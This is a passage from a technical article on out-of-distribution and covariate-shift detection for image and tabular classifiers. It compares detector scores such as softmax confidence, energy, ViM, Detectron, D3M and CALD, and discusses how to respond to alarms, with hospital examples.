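| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 84.8% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |
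| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 65.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD it was 0.3 points worse, and no score beat maximum softmax probability by more than 0.9 points. Among the images on which the methods disagreed most, ViM tended to flag pictures resembling textures, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more such pictures, so part of the newer scores' advantage there may have come from differences in style.

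All nine scores did worse than chance at ranking new classes as more unusual than renditions or sketches of known classes. ViM ranked a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a new kind of object in 68% of pairs. With corrupted photographs in place of sketches, the AUROCs ranged from 40% to 56%.

These figures alone don't show that the alarms were mistaken, because networks misclassify many sketches. The researchers therefore counted only images that the network classified correctly. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images and measured how many correct predictions it would also discard:

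| Score | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18% | 42% | 54% |
| Energy | 19% | 61% | 67% |
| ViM | 22% | 69% | 85% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 58% | 83% | 92% |

Energy and ViM performed only slightly worse than maximum softmax probability on ordinary photographs, but much worse once the style changed. A hospital that chose among these detectors using only images from its old scanner wouldn't see a similar gap on images from a new one.

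Renditions might also be less like ImageNet photographs than the new classes are. To check, the researchers measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet picture, using a separate network trained on other images without labels. They compared groups of renditions and new-class images at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily. The line fitted to energy's results started at an AUROC of about 86% for renditions and 77% for new classes. Maximum softmax probability showed no significant difference.

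### The zoomed ostrich and the untrained networks

A small change in framing can have a similar effect. When the researchers zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, a ResNet-50 still classified it correctly. Its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%, still higher than its confidence on 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Energy, ViM and ReAct had all ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of those images, but they ranked the zoomed version as more familiar than only 84%, 62% and 61% of them, respectively. Because this is a single picture, it can't show how common the problem is.

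Another check used ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about any class, so the researchers argue that no image is in-distribution for it and a detector should perform at chance. Across five such networks, detectors consistently ranked blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as more familiar. They also tended to rank renditions as more familiar. The scores must have depended on basic properties of the images, such as the amount of fine detail.

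The argument works best for scores that use only the logits. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance compare each image with the embeddings of a reference set, which defines what is in-distribution even if the network is untrained. Random features can be useful for such comparisons, as Rabanser and colleagues found with an untrained autoencoder, so it is not always a fault if these distance scores do better than chance on an untrained network.

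The same experiment gives some evidence that the new dataset is clean. Detectors on untrained networks ranked ImageNet-OOD images about as high as ordinary ImageNet photographs, which we would expect if the two sets have similar basic properties.

### Why softmax probability is better at finding errors

Maximum softmax probability performed best in every failure-detection test in the study, including those with renditions, sketches and corrupted photographs. This makes sense because training fits the softmax probabilities to the labels, and the largest one is the network's estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. If the estimates were exact, no other score computed from the embedding could better rank correct and incorrect predictions of known classes. There is no such guarantee for new classes, or for shifted inputs on which the estimates are wrong.

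Max-Logit was 0.7 points better than maximum softmax probability at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. A breakdown of the AUROCs shows why:

| Comparison | Maximum softmax probability | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| New classes against correctly classified images | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| New classes against misclassified images | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Misclassified against correctly classified images | 86.4% | 77.7% |

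Max-Logit was no better at separating new-class images from images that the network classified correctly. Its new-class detection score was higher only because it ranked known-class images that the network misclassified as more familiar. This improves the score because those images are in-distribution, but it makes the detector less useful for safety.

The gap between the two scores also depends on which failures are common. The overall failure-detection results fit a test in which about three quarters of the failures were new-class images. In a hospital where unknown diseases are rare and most failures are ordinary misdiagnoses, the gap would be closer to the 8.7 points in the last row than to 2.8.

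Averly and Chao reached similar conclusions using a wider range of networks. Maximum softmax probability was generally best at detecting misclassified images, both ordinary and shifted, while no score was consistently best at detecting new classes. Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate networks. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was an exception, as it was more accurate than many other networks but its errors were harder to detect. The recipe included label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions.

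### What later studies confirm and revise

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern but drew a different conclusion. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, energy and Max-Logit had AUROCs within half a point of that of maximum softmax probability on new ImageNet classes, both easy and hard. On renditions, energy had an AUROC of 87.0%, Max-Logit 86.7% and maximum softmax probability 80.5%. They recommend Max-Logit and energy because they count detecting a rendition as a success, whereas full-spectrum detection would count it as an error.

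To combine detection with accuracy, the paper also proposes "outlier-aware accuracy". This is the share of test images that either are classified correctly and accepted by the detector, or come from the shifted data and are both misclassified and rejected. If 60 of 100 images are of the first kind and 20 are of the second, the score is 80%. Averaged over all thresholds, maximum softmax probability reached 66.1%, Max-Logit 65.8% and energy 65.5%, so the lead slightly reverses once correct predictions count.

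Distance scores do better with newer networks than their low ranking suggests. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 did far better than those from networks trained only on ImageNet. In one test with closely related classes, nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2 embeddings had an FPR@95 of 17%. This score's poor results in the 2023 study were therefore partly due to the networks. DINOv2 isn't reliable for every task, though, since it failed to recognize unseen tissue types.

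Normalizing the embeddings also helps. In tests on 47 ImageNet networks, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that Mahalanobis++, which normalizes them, was the best score in 34% of comparisons, and plain Mahalanobis distance in 6%.

Their study confirms that softmax-based scores are better at finding misclassified images, for both convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. Other scores did better on OOD datasets. For example, energy and Max-Logit did better for convolutional networks when the new classes were similar to the training classes. However, OOD datasets such as house numbers and textures differ from the training data in style as well as class, so these results don't show that those scores are better at recognizing new classes.

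Researchers have still not settled whether a detector should flag shifted images of known classes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) runs a full-spectrum test on ImageNet, in which a detector should accept such images. A version of ASH did best, and the paper's own method was comparable to the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats corrupted photographs, renditions and Baek and colleagues' re-photographed pictures as inputs to flag. Accepting a shifted picture of a known object would raise a detector's score in the first test and lower it in the second, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

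### Is a cat a new class or a new kind of animal?

One objection to all of this work is that no dataset can fully separate new classes from new styles. A network could learn to tell dogs from vehicles by recognizing animals in general. A cat is then a new class if the label means "dog", but a covariate-shifted example of a known class if it means "animal". Averly and Chao point out that we could also treat each combination of style and class as its own class, in which case a sketch of a dog would belong to a new class.

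The purpose of the system often determines whether "dog" is a correct answer for a cat, which the images alone can't determine. Calling a cat a dog does no harm if a car uses the network to brake for animals, but it is an error if a vet uses the network to fill in medical records. We must still make this decision when we use failure detection.

*ImageNet-OOD* leaves out the doubtful cases. It broadens each known class as far as WordNet allows without merging it with another known class, then excludes everything that the broader class covers from the test. In the example, "dog" would become "animal", so the test would leave out the cat.

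New objects come with new backgrounds and colours, so some covariate shift must remain. But any remaining difference in style should make the new classes easier to detect, especially for scores that are sensitive to style. Yet those scores gained almost nothing over maximum softmax probability. The remaining shift therefore doesn't explain the main finding, although an AUROC of 80% may overstate how well detectors recognize new classes rather than new styles.

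Another way to limit covariate shift is to divide a single dataset. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) splits ImageNet's classes into known and new ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides. A network such as CLIP can be tested without retraining if it receives only the names of the known classes. Because its original training data may have included the "new" classes, the test measures whether it can detect that an image fits none of those names, rather than how it responds to something absent from its training data.

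Varying one thing at a time is easier than building a single perfect dataset. Photographing the same objects under different lighting changes the style but not the classes. To change the classes while keeping the style similar, we can hold out some classes from one dataset. A detector's response to each change is informative even if neither test isolates that change completely.

### Designing an evaluation

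For someone choosing a detector, these results suggest the following steps:

1. **State what the detector should flag and why.** Decide what will happen after an alarm, and write down what each class includes. If a doctor will review flagged X-rays, the target is probably failures. If a technician will inspect the scanner, it is any change in the images.

2. **Include shifted inputs of known classes.** Test them at several strengths, alongside ordinary inputs, new classes in a familiar style and new classes in a different style. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that "near-OOD" datasets usually change only the classes, while "far-OOD" ones change the style too and are easier to detect. Success on the latter alone is not evidence of new-class detection.

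3. **State which inputs the threshold must accept.** Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly. The usual rule accepts 950 of the 1,000. Averly and Chao instead accept 95% of the correctly classified images, or 760 of the 800, so the detector is free to reject the 200 errors. This allowed a stricter threshold and improved the detection of new classes for every score they tested.

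4. **Report each group separately.** A pooled AUROC depends on how many images of each kind the test contains, as the digits experiment showed. Jaziri and colleagues add that even different covariate shifts may need different responses, since it may be possible to clean up a noisy image while another has to be thrown away.

5. **Report failure detection separately from new-class detection.** Use maximum softmax probability as the baseline, and give the network's accuracy on both ordinary and shifted inputs. A change in training can improve detection but reduce accuracy, as Li and colleagues found with outlier exposure. The share of accepted inputs that the network gets wrong is also useful. If a detector accepts 800 images and 40 of the predictions are wrong, the remaining error rate is 5%.

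6. **Check whether style alone can solve the test.** If first-layer statistics separate known from new classes as well as the detector does, the test can't show that the detector recognizes new classes.

Suppose a hospital tests two detectors on 1,000 images from a new scanner, of which the network diagnoses 900 correctly, and 100 images of an unknown disease. Both detectors flag 5% of ordinary images. Detector A flags 600 of the scanner images and 80 of the disease images, while detector B flags 100 of the scanner images and 50 of the disease images. The network diagnosed at least 500 of the 600 scanner images flagged by A correctly, because it made only 100 errors on the scanner images. A is the better choice for noticing the new scanner. To choose a detector for deciding which diagnoses a doctor should check, the hospital also needs to know how many of those 100 errors each one flagged.

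## Deciding whether a covariate shift is harming the predictions

A covariate shift that is easy to detect can lower a model's accuracy, raise it, or leave it unchanged. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on X-rays of adults, who make up 90% of patients, and 60% accurate on X-rays of children, who make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If a children's ward opens and the two groups become equally common, overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, even though accuracy within each group hasn't changed. The same shift would have left overall accuracy unchanged if the network were equally accurate on both groups, and raised it if the network were more accurate on children.

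A two-sample test on the images would give the same result in all three cases, because it compares only the inputs. To tell the cases apart, a monitor also needs evidence about where the network makes mistakes. That evidence can come from old labelled data, the network's confidence, or other models trained on the same data.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates accuracy on new data by counting each old labelled example more or less heavily, so that together they represent the new mix of inputs:

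estimated accuracy = average over old examples of w(x) × (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong)

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 old labelled X-rays. The network's predictions are correct for 855 of the 900 adults and 60 of the 100 children. Each adult gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each child a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted total of correct predictions is 775 out of 1,000, which matches the true accuracy of 77.5%.

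For images, a domain classifier can estimate the weights, as in *WATCH*. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new images gives an image an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

According to Ulichney and Coston (2026) in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, this kind of estimate requires the relation between inputs and labels to be the same in both populations, which nobody can check without new labels. It also requires the ratio p_new(x) / p_old(x) to stay below some finite limit, so the old data must cover every kind of new input.

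The estimate becomes imprecise well before this second condition fails. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the 1,000 weighted X-rays are worth about 360 unweighted ones. If children had made up only 1% of the old data, the 1,000 X-rays would be worth about 40, and the estimate for half of the new patients would depend on ten children.

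If the old data contain no children, reweighting cannot correct for their absence. The weighted average covers only adults and is 95%. The true accuracy could be anything from 47.5% to 97.5%, depending on the network's accuracy on children's X-rays. Labels for 50 of the children would narrow this range by giving an estimate of that accuracy with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points.

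A new scanner can cause the same problem even if the patients don't change. A domain classifier may recognize the new scanner's images almost perfectly, and then the old images all get weights near zero. Computing the weights from embeddings can help if the network ignores the scanner's effects, but this approach relies on p(y|z) staying the same. A covariate shift in the images doesn't guarantee that, as the example of the two lung shadows showed.

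Old labels may also come from an unusual group of patients. For instance, doctors may order a follow-up test for 80% of patients with a suspicious X-ray and 20% of the others, so only those patients have a confirmed diagnosis. Ulichney and Coston correct for such selective labels with a second weight:

total weight = (p_new(x) / p_old(x)) × (1 / probability that doctors test a patient like x)

Each tested patient with an unsuspicious X-ray then stands for five such patients. The correction works only if the decision to test depends on recorded facts and doctors test at least some patients of every kind. Ulichney and Coston combine the weights with a second model that predicts the network's expected error for each input. In experiments with electronic health records, their method tracked the true error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

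### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

Some methods estimate accuracy without a density ratio, so they can be applied even to inputs unlike any in the old data. The simplest averages the network's top softmax probability over the new inputs. If the probabilities are still calibrated, this average equals the accuracy.

Average thresholded confidence can estimate accuracy on new images even if the network is overconfident. Suppose the network classifies 900 of 1,000 labelled validation images correctly. The method finds the confidence level that 900 of those images exceed, say 70%. If 820 of 1,000 new images exceed 70%, it estimates an accuracy of 82%. This estimate is accurate only if the share of new images above the threshold still matches the share the network gets right.

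A covariate shift can break that match, making the accuracy estimate too low or too high. In an earlier example, blurring an X-ray lowered its top probability from 66% to 50% without changing the answer. A batch of such images would lower the estimate even if the network made no new mistakes. With the two lung shadows, the network's confidence stayed at 76% while the share of patients with pneumonia fell to 34%, so the estimate would not reflect a large loss of accuracy.

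Another approach is to train a second network on the same data from a different random start and count how often the two disagree. Under some conditions, the disagreement rate equals the error rate. Suppose 90% of independently trained networks predict "pneumonia" for a certain kind of image and 10% predict "healthy", and 90% of patients with such images have pneumonia. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and a single randomly chosen network is wrong equally often, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

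The disagreement rate and the error rate match because the share of networks that choose each answer equals the share of patients for whom that answer is right. If only half of the patients with such images had pneumonia after a shift, the networks would still disagree 18% of the time but would be wrong 50% of the time. Networks trained on the same data often learn the same shortcuts, so they can all agree and be wrong.

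### Training a second model to disagree

A stricter check is to search for a model that fits the training data just as well but gives different answers on the new data. If such a model is easy to find, the training data do little to settle what the right answers are. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron:

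1. Record the deployed model's predictions on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second model of the same type to predict the training labels correctly but to contradict the deployed model on the new batch.
3. Train further models in the same way, each on the new inputs where all the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed model. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one model disagrees.
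4. Repeat the process with unseen inputs from the original distribution, and raise an alarm if disagreement is significantly higher on the new batch.

If the new patients are adults like those in the training data, a second model can't disagree with the deployed one on many of them without also misclassifying training images. If the new patients are children and the training data contain only adults, the second model can disagree on many of them with little loss of accuracy on the training images.

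With two classes, the second model only has to learn reversed answers. With N classes, Ginsberg and colleagues use the disagreement cross-entropy:

disagreement loss = −(1 / (N − 1)) × sum of log(probability of class c) over all classes c except the deployed model's answer

This loss is lowest when the second model spreads its probability evenly over the other classes. Each new input gets a weight of 1 / (batch size + 1), so a batch of 20 has a combined weight of 20/21. Contradicting every prediction in that batch therefore counts slightly less than getting one more training example right.

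Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a related test can detect covariate shift. Suppose the second model makes predictions on ten new inputs and ten old ones, all unseen in training. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to disagree more often on the new inputs or on the old ones, and the chance of a tie is at least 18%. The chance of more disagreement on the new inputs is therefore at most 41%, so a higher chance implies a shift. Detectron, however, trains and measures disagreement on the same inputs, because splitting a small batch would leave too few. They report that Detectron outperformed existing tests, particularly with as few as ten new inputs.

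However, the theorem covers only whether a shift exists, not whether it does harm. The deployed network may read children's X-rays correctly because pneumonia looks similar at every age, but a flexible second model could still learn to recognize children and give the opposite answers for them. To reduce this problem, the researchers train the second model with the same regularization and data augmentation as the first. For example, if the original training included random changes in brightness, a change in brightness should make it hard for the second model to learn to disagree with the first.

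Detectron also needs the training data every time it checks a batch, which may be impractical or conflict with privacy rules. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this with a method called D3M. Its last layer is Bayesian, so for each input it produces a distribution of possible logits instead of a single set. The method has three stages:

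1. **Train** the feature extractor and the Bayesian last layer on labelled data.
2. **Calibrate** on batches of held-out ordinary data. For each batch, draw many alternative sets of labels from the model's distribution, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions.
3. **Deploy** the model, calculate the same maximum for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the calibration values.

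This takes much less computation than training new models, but the alternatives are less varied because only the last layer is uncertain. To increase the variety, the method adjusts the softmax temperature and draws each label at random from the resulting probabilities.

That choice makes D3M behave much like a measure of average confidence. If the model gives its usual answer a 90% probability on each of 100 inputs, a random set of labels will disagree with those answers on about 10 inputs, and the set with the most disagreements out of 100 will disagree on about 17 or 18. Lower confidence raises these numbers. But if the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of input, D3M will find little disagreement. The paper proves that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

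### A flaw in the disagreement losses

A test that searches for disagreement can miss a harmful shift if its training loss steers the search badly. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that two common losses have this problem, including the one in Detectron. The quantity that these methods aim to maximize is the disagreement discrepancy:

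discrepancy = disagreement rate on new data − disagreement rate on old data

Counting disagreements gives no useful gradient to train on, so researchers replace the count with a smooth loss. Marchant and colleagues show that minimizing either of two such losses can fail to maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

Detectron's loss can make the second model agree with the original when it should disagree. Suppose there are ten classes, both datasets have equal weight, and an input is three times as common in the new data as in the old. The second model should disagree on this input, because doing so adds three times as much disagreement on the new data as on the old. But the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the original answer a probability of 25% and each of the other nine classes 8.3%, so the original answer is still the most likely and the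 model agrees. For this loss to produce disagreement, the input would have to be more than nine times as common in the new data, though this problem doesn't occur with only two classes.

The flaw affects error bounds as well as alarms. A model that always gave the true labels would be one possible second model, and its discrepancy would equal the rise in the deployed model's error. If the search includes such a model, that rise is at most the largest discrepancy that any model in the search can reach. If training stops short of this maximum, the bound may be too low and make a failing model look safe.

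To fix this, Marchant and colleagues designed a new disagreement loss to pair with the usual cross-entropy on old data, and proved that minimizing the two together maximizes the discrepancy in the limit. The new loss yielded a larger discrepancy than existing losses in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. It was also more robust when they chose the new data adversarially, and it gave a test for harmful covariate shift more statistical power. The proof assumes the second model can be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will find the maximum.

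### CALD and tabular foundation models

Retraining is especially awkward for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are foundation models for tables, pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. For a new task, a PFN takes labelled examples and unlabelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, developed a test called CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) for two such models, TabPFN and TabICL. It retrains only the last few layers, and only briefly:

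1. Set aside 128 labelled examples from the original distribution as an "anchor".
2. Record the model's predictions on a batch of 128 unlabelled inputs.
3. Fine-tune the last layers for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting the recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Measure the loss on the anchor, then restore the original model.
5. Do this for 50 batches of ordinary data. Raise an alarm if a new batch leaves an anchor loss lower than about 95% of those values.

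A low anchor loss is a warning sign because it means the two goals did not conflict. If the batch resembles the anchor, changing the answers on one spoils the answers on the other. For a small training step, the effect is approximately:

change in anchor loss = −η ‖g_a‖² − η (g_a · g_e)

Here η is the learning rate, g_a is the gradient of the anchor loss, and g_e is the gradient of the disagreement loss. The theory predicts that g_a · g_e is negative on ordinary batches, which slows the improvement on the anchor, and close to zero on strongly shifted batches.

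The researchers prove that this separates ordinary from shifted batches when the shift is extreme. They checked the proof's condition on ten datasets, and none met it. But when they measured the gradients directly, the conflict was indeed weaker for shifted batches on nine of the ten.

CALD uses the same disagreement loss as Detectron, so it may also fail to find the most disagreement. This affects CALD less directly, because it measures the anchor loss and compares it with values from ordinary batches. Its 50 steps take 8.4 seconds per batch for TabPFN and 2.8 for TabICL on an Nvidia H100, compared with at most 0.67 seconds for simpler detectors.

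### Fourteen shifts, half of them called benign

CALD was tested on 14 shifts, seven in ordinary tabular data and seven in data whose columns are embeddings of images or text. The table shows how much each shift changed accuracy and how often CALD raised an alarm. The first seven rows are the shifts counted as benign, and the last seven are those counted as harmful.

| Dataset | What changes | Accuracy, in points | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
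|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Men to women | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | Emergency to elective admissions | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | New reviewers | −1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit default | University to graduate-school education | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables income | One US state to another | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | Mid-2008 to late 2008 | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
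| CelebA faces | Pairing of hair colour and gender | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments | Comments that mention identity groups | −7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 tissue | New hospital | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | Birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected images | −12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland to Hungarian patients | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
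| PACS | Photographs to art, cartoons and sketches | −27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype forests | Low to high elevation | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

The line between benign and harmful is a fall of 4.8 percentage points, which comes from a formula for sampling error:

cut = √(ln(1 / 0.05) / 1,280) = 4.8%

The threshold is the smallest fall in accuracy that 1,280 labelled examples can reliably distinguish from chance variation. It doesn't depend on how much the lost accuracy would matter to a user. With four times as many examples, the threshold would be 2.4 points, and the shifts in credit default, Folktables, bank marketing and CelebA would all count as harmful. CALD's alarms on bank marketing would then count as correct.

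### Detectors that alarm at nearly everything

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 simpler detectors. The next table shows results for nine of the 17 rows in their main comparison, averaged equally across datasets. A good detector would score close to 100% in both columns. GradOrth measures how much of an embedding lies in the main directions of ordinary embeddings.

| Detector | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
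|---|---|---|
| CALD, TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| CALD, TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 45% | 95% |
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 47% | 88% |
| GradOrth | 64% | 76% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 61% | 65% |
| MMD | 17% | 94% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 14% | 86% |
| Domain classifier | 9% | 89% |

MMD, nearest-neighbour distance and the domain classifier caught most harmful shifts, but they also raised alarms on more than 80% of benign batches. Their alarms therefore show that the inputs have changed but help little in deciding whether accuracy has fallen.

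CALD with TabICL has the best overall balance in this table, but CALD with TabPFN does only slightly better than maximum softmax probability on benign shifts and much worse on harmful ones. The paper's summary often uses whichever version of CALD did better on each dataset, which nobody could know in advance without labels.

CALD raises an alarm only when the anchor loss falls. On Adult income, the loss separated shifted from ordinary batches perfectly, but it rose, so CALD raised no alarm. The loss also usually rose on Folktables with TabPFN and on CelebA with TabICL. Accuracy improved on Adult income, so the rise there could be a real sign of easier inputs, but accuracy fell slightly in the other two cases.

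The simpler detectors may not have had the same advantage. The researchers set the direction of these detectors' scores so that AUROC would be at least 50%, which can cause a rise in confidence to trigger an alarm. This would explain why maximum softmax probability raised an alarm on every Adult income batch, even though the model was more accurate on women.

The main results also depend on tuning with known shifts. For each dataset and model, the researchers tried three learning rates and chose the largest that gave a stable difference between ordinary and shifted batches. A hospital watching for an unknown shift couldn't do this, because it would have no examples of the shift to tune on. CALD's guarantee that at most 7% of unshifted batches will cause an alarm requires settings fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover this tuning.

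Nguyen and colleagues found that average AUROC fell by only 0.5 points when they used one fixed learning rate, and false alarms on unshifted batches averaged between 6% and 7%. Results on individual datasets changed much more. With TabPFN, the alarm rate on PACS fell from 100% to 37%, while the rate on Camelyon17 rose from 19% to 100%. Tuning therefore didn't inflate the average by much, but results for any one dataset are a poor guide to what a user would get.

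### A confidence check did better than CALD alone

To reduce false alarms, the researchers added a second signal:

confidence drop = average probability of the true class on old data − average top-class probability on the new batch

They prove that this approximates the fall in accuracy under several assumptions. For example, the shifted part of the data must be so unfamiliar that the model gives the same prediction for all of it, and the model's confidence in that prediction must match how often it is right. Checking that match requires new labels.

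The proof also assumes that the average probability of the true class is close to the model's accuracy, which can fail even for a calibrated model. Suppose a two-class model always assigns 80% probability to its answer and is right 80% of the time. The true class gets an average probability of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, so the confidence drop is 68% − 80% = −12 points even with no shift. Setting the alarm threshold on ordinary batches would correct for this, but the confidence drop still isn't a reliable estimate of lost accuracy.

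The researchers then tested both signals with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, including a second version of Camelyon17:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both must agree | 83% | 77% |

The paper recommends requiring both signals, but the confidence check alone beat CALD alone in both columns. The check needs no fine-tuning and depends only on the model's average confidence in the new batch. However, it raised alarms on every bank marketing batch, where confidence fell sharply, and it would miss a shift that made the model confidently wrong. In this experiment, also requiring the much more elaborate CALD test reduced false alarms only modestly and missed many more harmful shifts.

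### Can any monitor track harm?

Nguyen and colleagues explain CALD's false alarms with a lemma about the accuracy gap:

fall in accuracy = average over old data of (r − 1) × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right)

Here r is the frequency of an example, together with its label, in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. In the example of adults and children, the adults' mistakes become rarer, which changes the overall error rate by 0.9 × 5% × (0.56 − 1) = −2 points. The children's mistakes become five times as common, which adds 0.1 × 40% × (5 − 1) = 16 points. The error rate therefore rises by 14 points, which matches the fall in accuracy from 91.5% to 77.5%.

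Accuracy changes only when mistakes become more or less common, but CALD's anchor loss can also respond when the mix of correctly classified inputs changes. With TabPFN, the gap in anchor loss between ordinary and shifted batches was 0.352 for diabetes readmission, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and only 0.069 for Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points. The signal grew as the researchers gradually increased one kind of harmful shift, but in an artificial example, a large enough shift in a harmless direction also triggered alarms.

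A monitor that measures only how far the features have moved can't track harm perfectly. The researchers conclude that this is true of every monitor based on features, but the lemma doesn't prove it for every monitor without new labels. Under covariate shift, r depends only on the input, so we can estimate it from unlabelled data wherever old and new inputs overlap. Combining r with the mistakes on the old labelled data gives the importance-weighted estimate, which approaches the true accuracy as the amount of data grows. Perfect tracking is impossible when p(y|x) may have changed or the old data don't cover the new inputs.

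### What happens when only the labels change

In a final experiment, the researchers applied two artificial shifts to ten datasets, using TabPFN. For concept shift, they swapped the class labels without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the ten datasets CALD's AUROC stayed within 3 points of its value without any shift. CALD never receives the new labels, so swapping them could not alone change its AUROC. On Covertype, AUROC rose from 57% to 79% because the way the researchers sampled the classes had also slightly changed the inputs.

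In the label shift tests, the class proportions changed while the inputs within each class stayed the same. Accuracy barely changed, but CALD detected the shift with an AUROC of 92% to 100% on seven datasets. It missed the shift on bank marketing and diabetes readmission, where the classes have such similar inputs that changing their proportions hardly affects the overall distribution of inputs.

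CALD can therefore flag a label shift that barely reduces accuracy and miss a concept shift that makes nearly every prediction wrong. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of harm. If a disease becomes more common, a network may give most patients the same diagnosis as before, but doctors who rely on its outdated probabilities will underestimate the risk.

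## Responding to an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on what caused it, and a repair for one kind of shift can make another worse.

| Diagnosis | Response | What goes wrong if the diagnosis is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Rescale the predicted probabilities | If a new scanner caused the change, the rescaled probabilities can be further from the truth than the old ones |
| Covariate shift | Abstain on affected inputs, correct the images or normalization statistics, or retrain | If prevalence changed, the correction moves embeddings that were in the right place |
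| Concept shift | Collect new labels and retrain on them | If only the inputs changed, the labelling delays a quicker repair |
| New class | Refer the inputs to a person | If the inputs belong to known classes, people check many predictions that were right |

Finding the cause takes time, and the network keeps making predictions in the meantime. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents software for tracking shifts in clinical data and recommends responses based on how a shift develops. After an abrupt change, it recommends an urgent review and, if necessary, a temporary freeze on automated use. It recommends scheduled retraining for gradual change and recalibration by season for seasonal change.

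### Rescaling probabilities after a label shift

If only the class proportions have changed, we can correct the network's probabilities without retraining it. Let p(k) be the proportion of class k in the training data and q(k) its estimated proportion now:

new p(k|x) = old p(k|x) × [q(k) / p(k)] / sum of old p(j|x) × [q(j) / p(j)] over all classes j

The classifier gave the X-ray probabilities of 66% for healthy, 24% for pneumonia and 10% for tuberculosis. Suppose these classes made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the training data and now make up 40%, 50% and 10%. Multiplying each probability by the class's current share divided by its training share gives 37.7, 60 and 10. Dividing each of these by their sum of 107.7 gives 35%, 56% and 9%, so the most likely diagnosis changes from healthy to pneumonia.

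Adding log[q(k) / p(k)] to each logit has the same effect. If the developers trained the network on extra examples of rare classes, p(k) must be class k's proportion in the training data, not in the hospital.

If a scanner change caused the 50% pneumonia estimate and the true share is still 20%, the rescaling has wrongly more than doubled the reported risk. Checking a small random sample of diagnoses before rescaling would usually reveal the mistake.

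### Correcting images, collecting labels and referring cases

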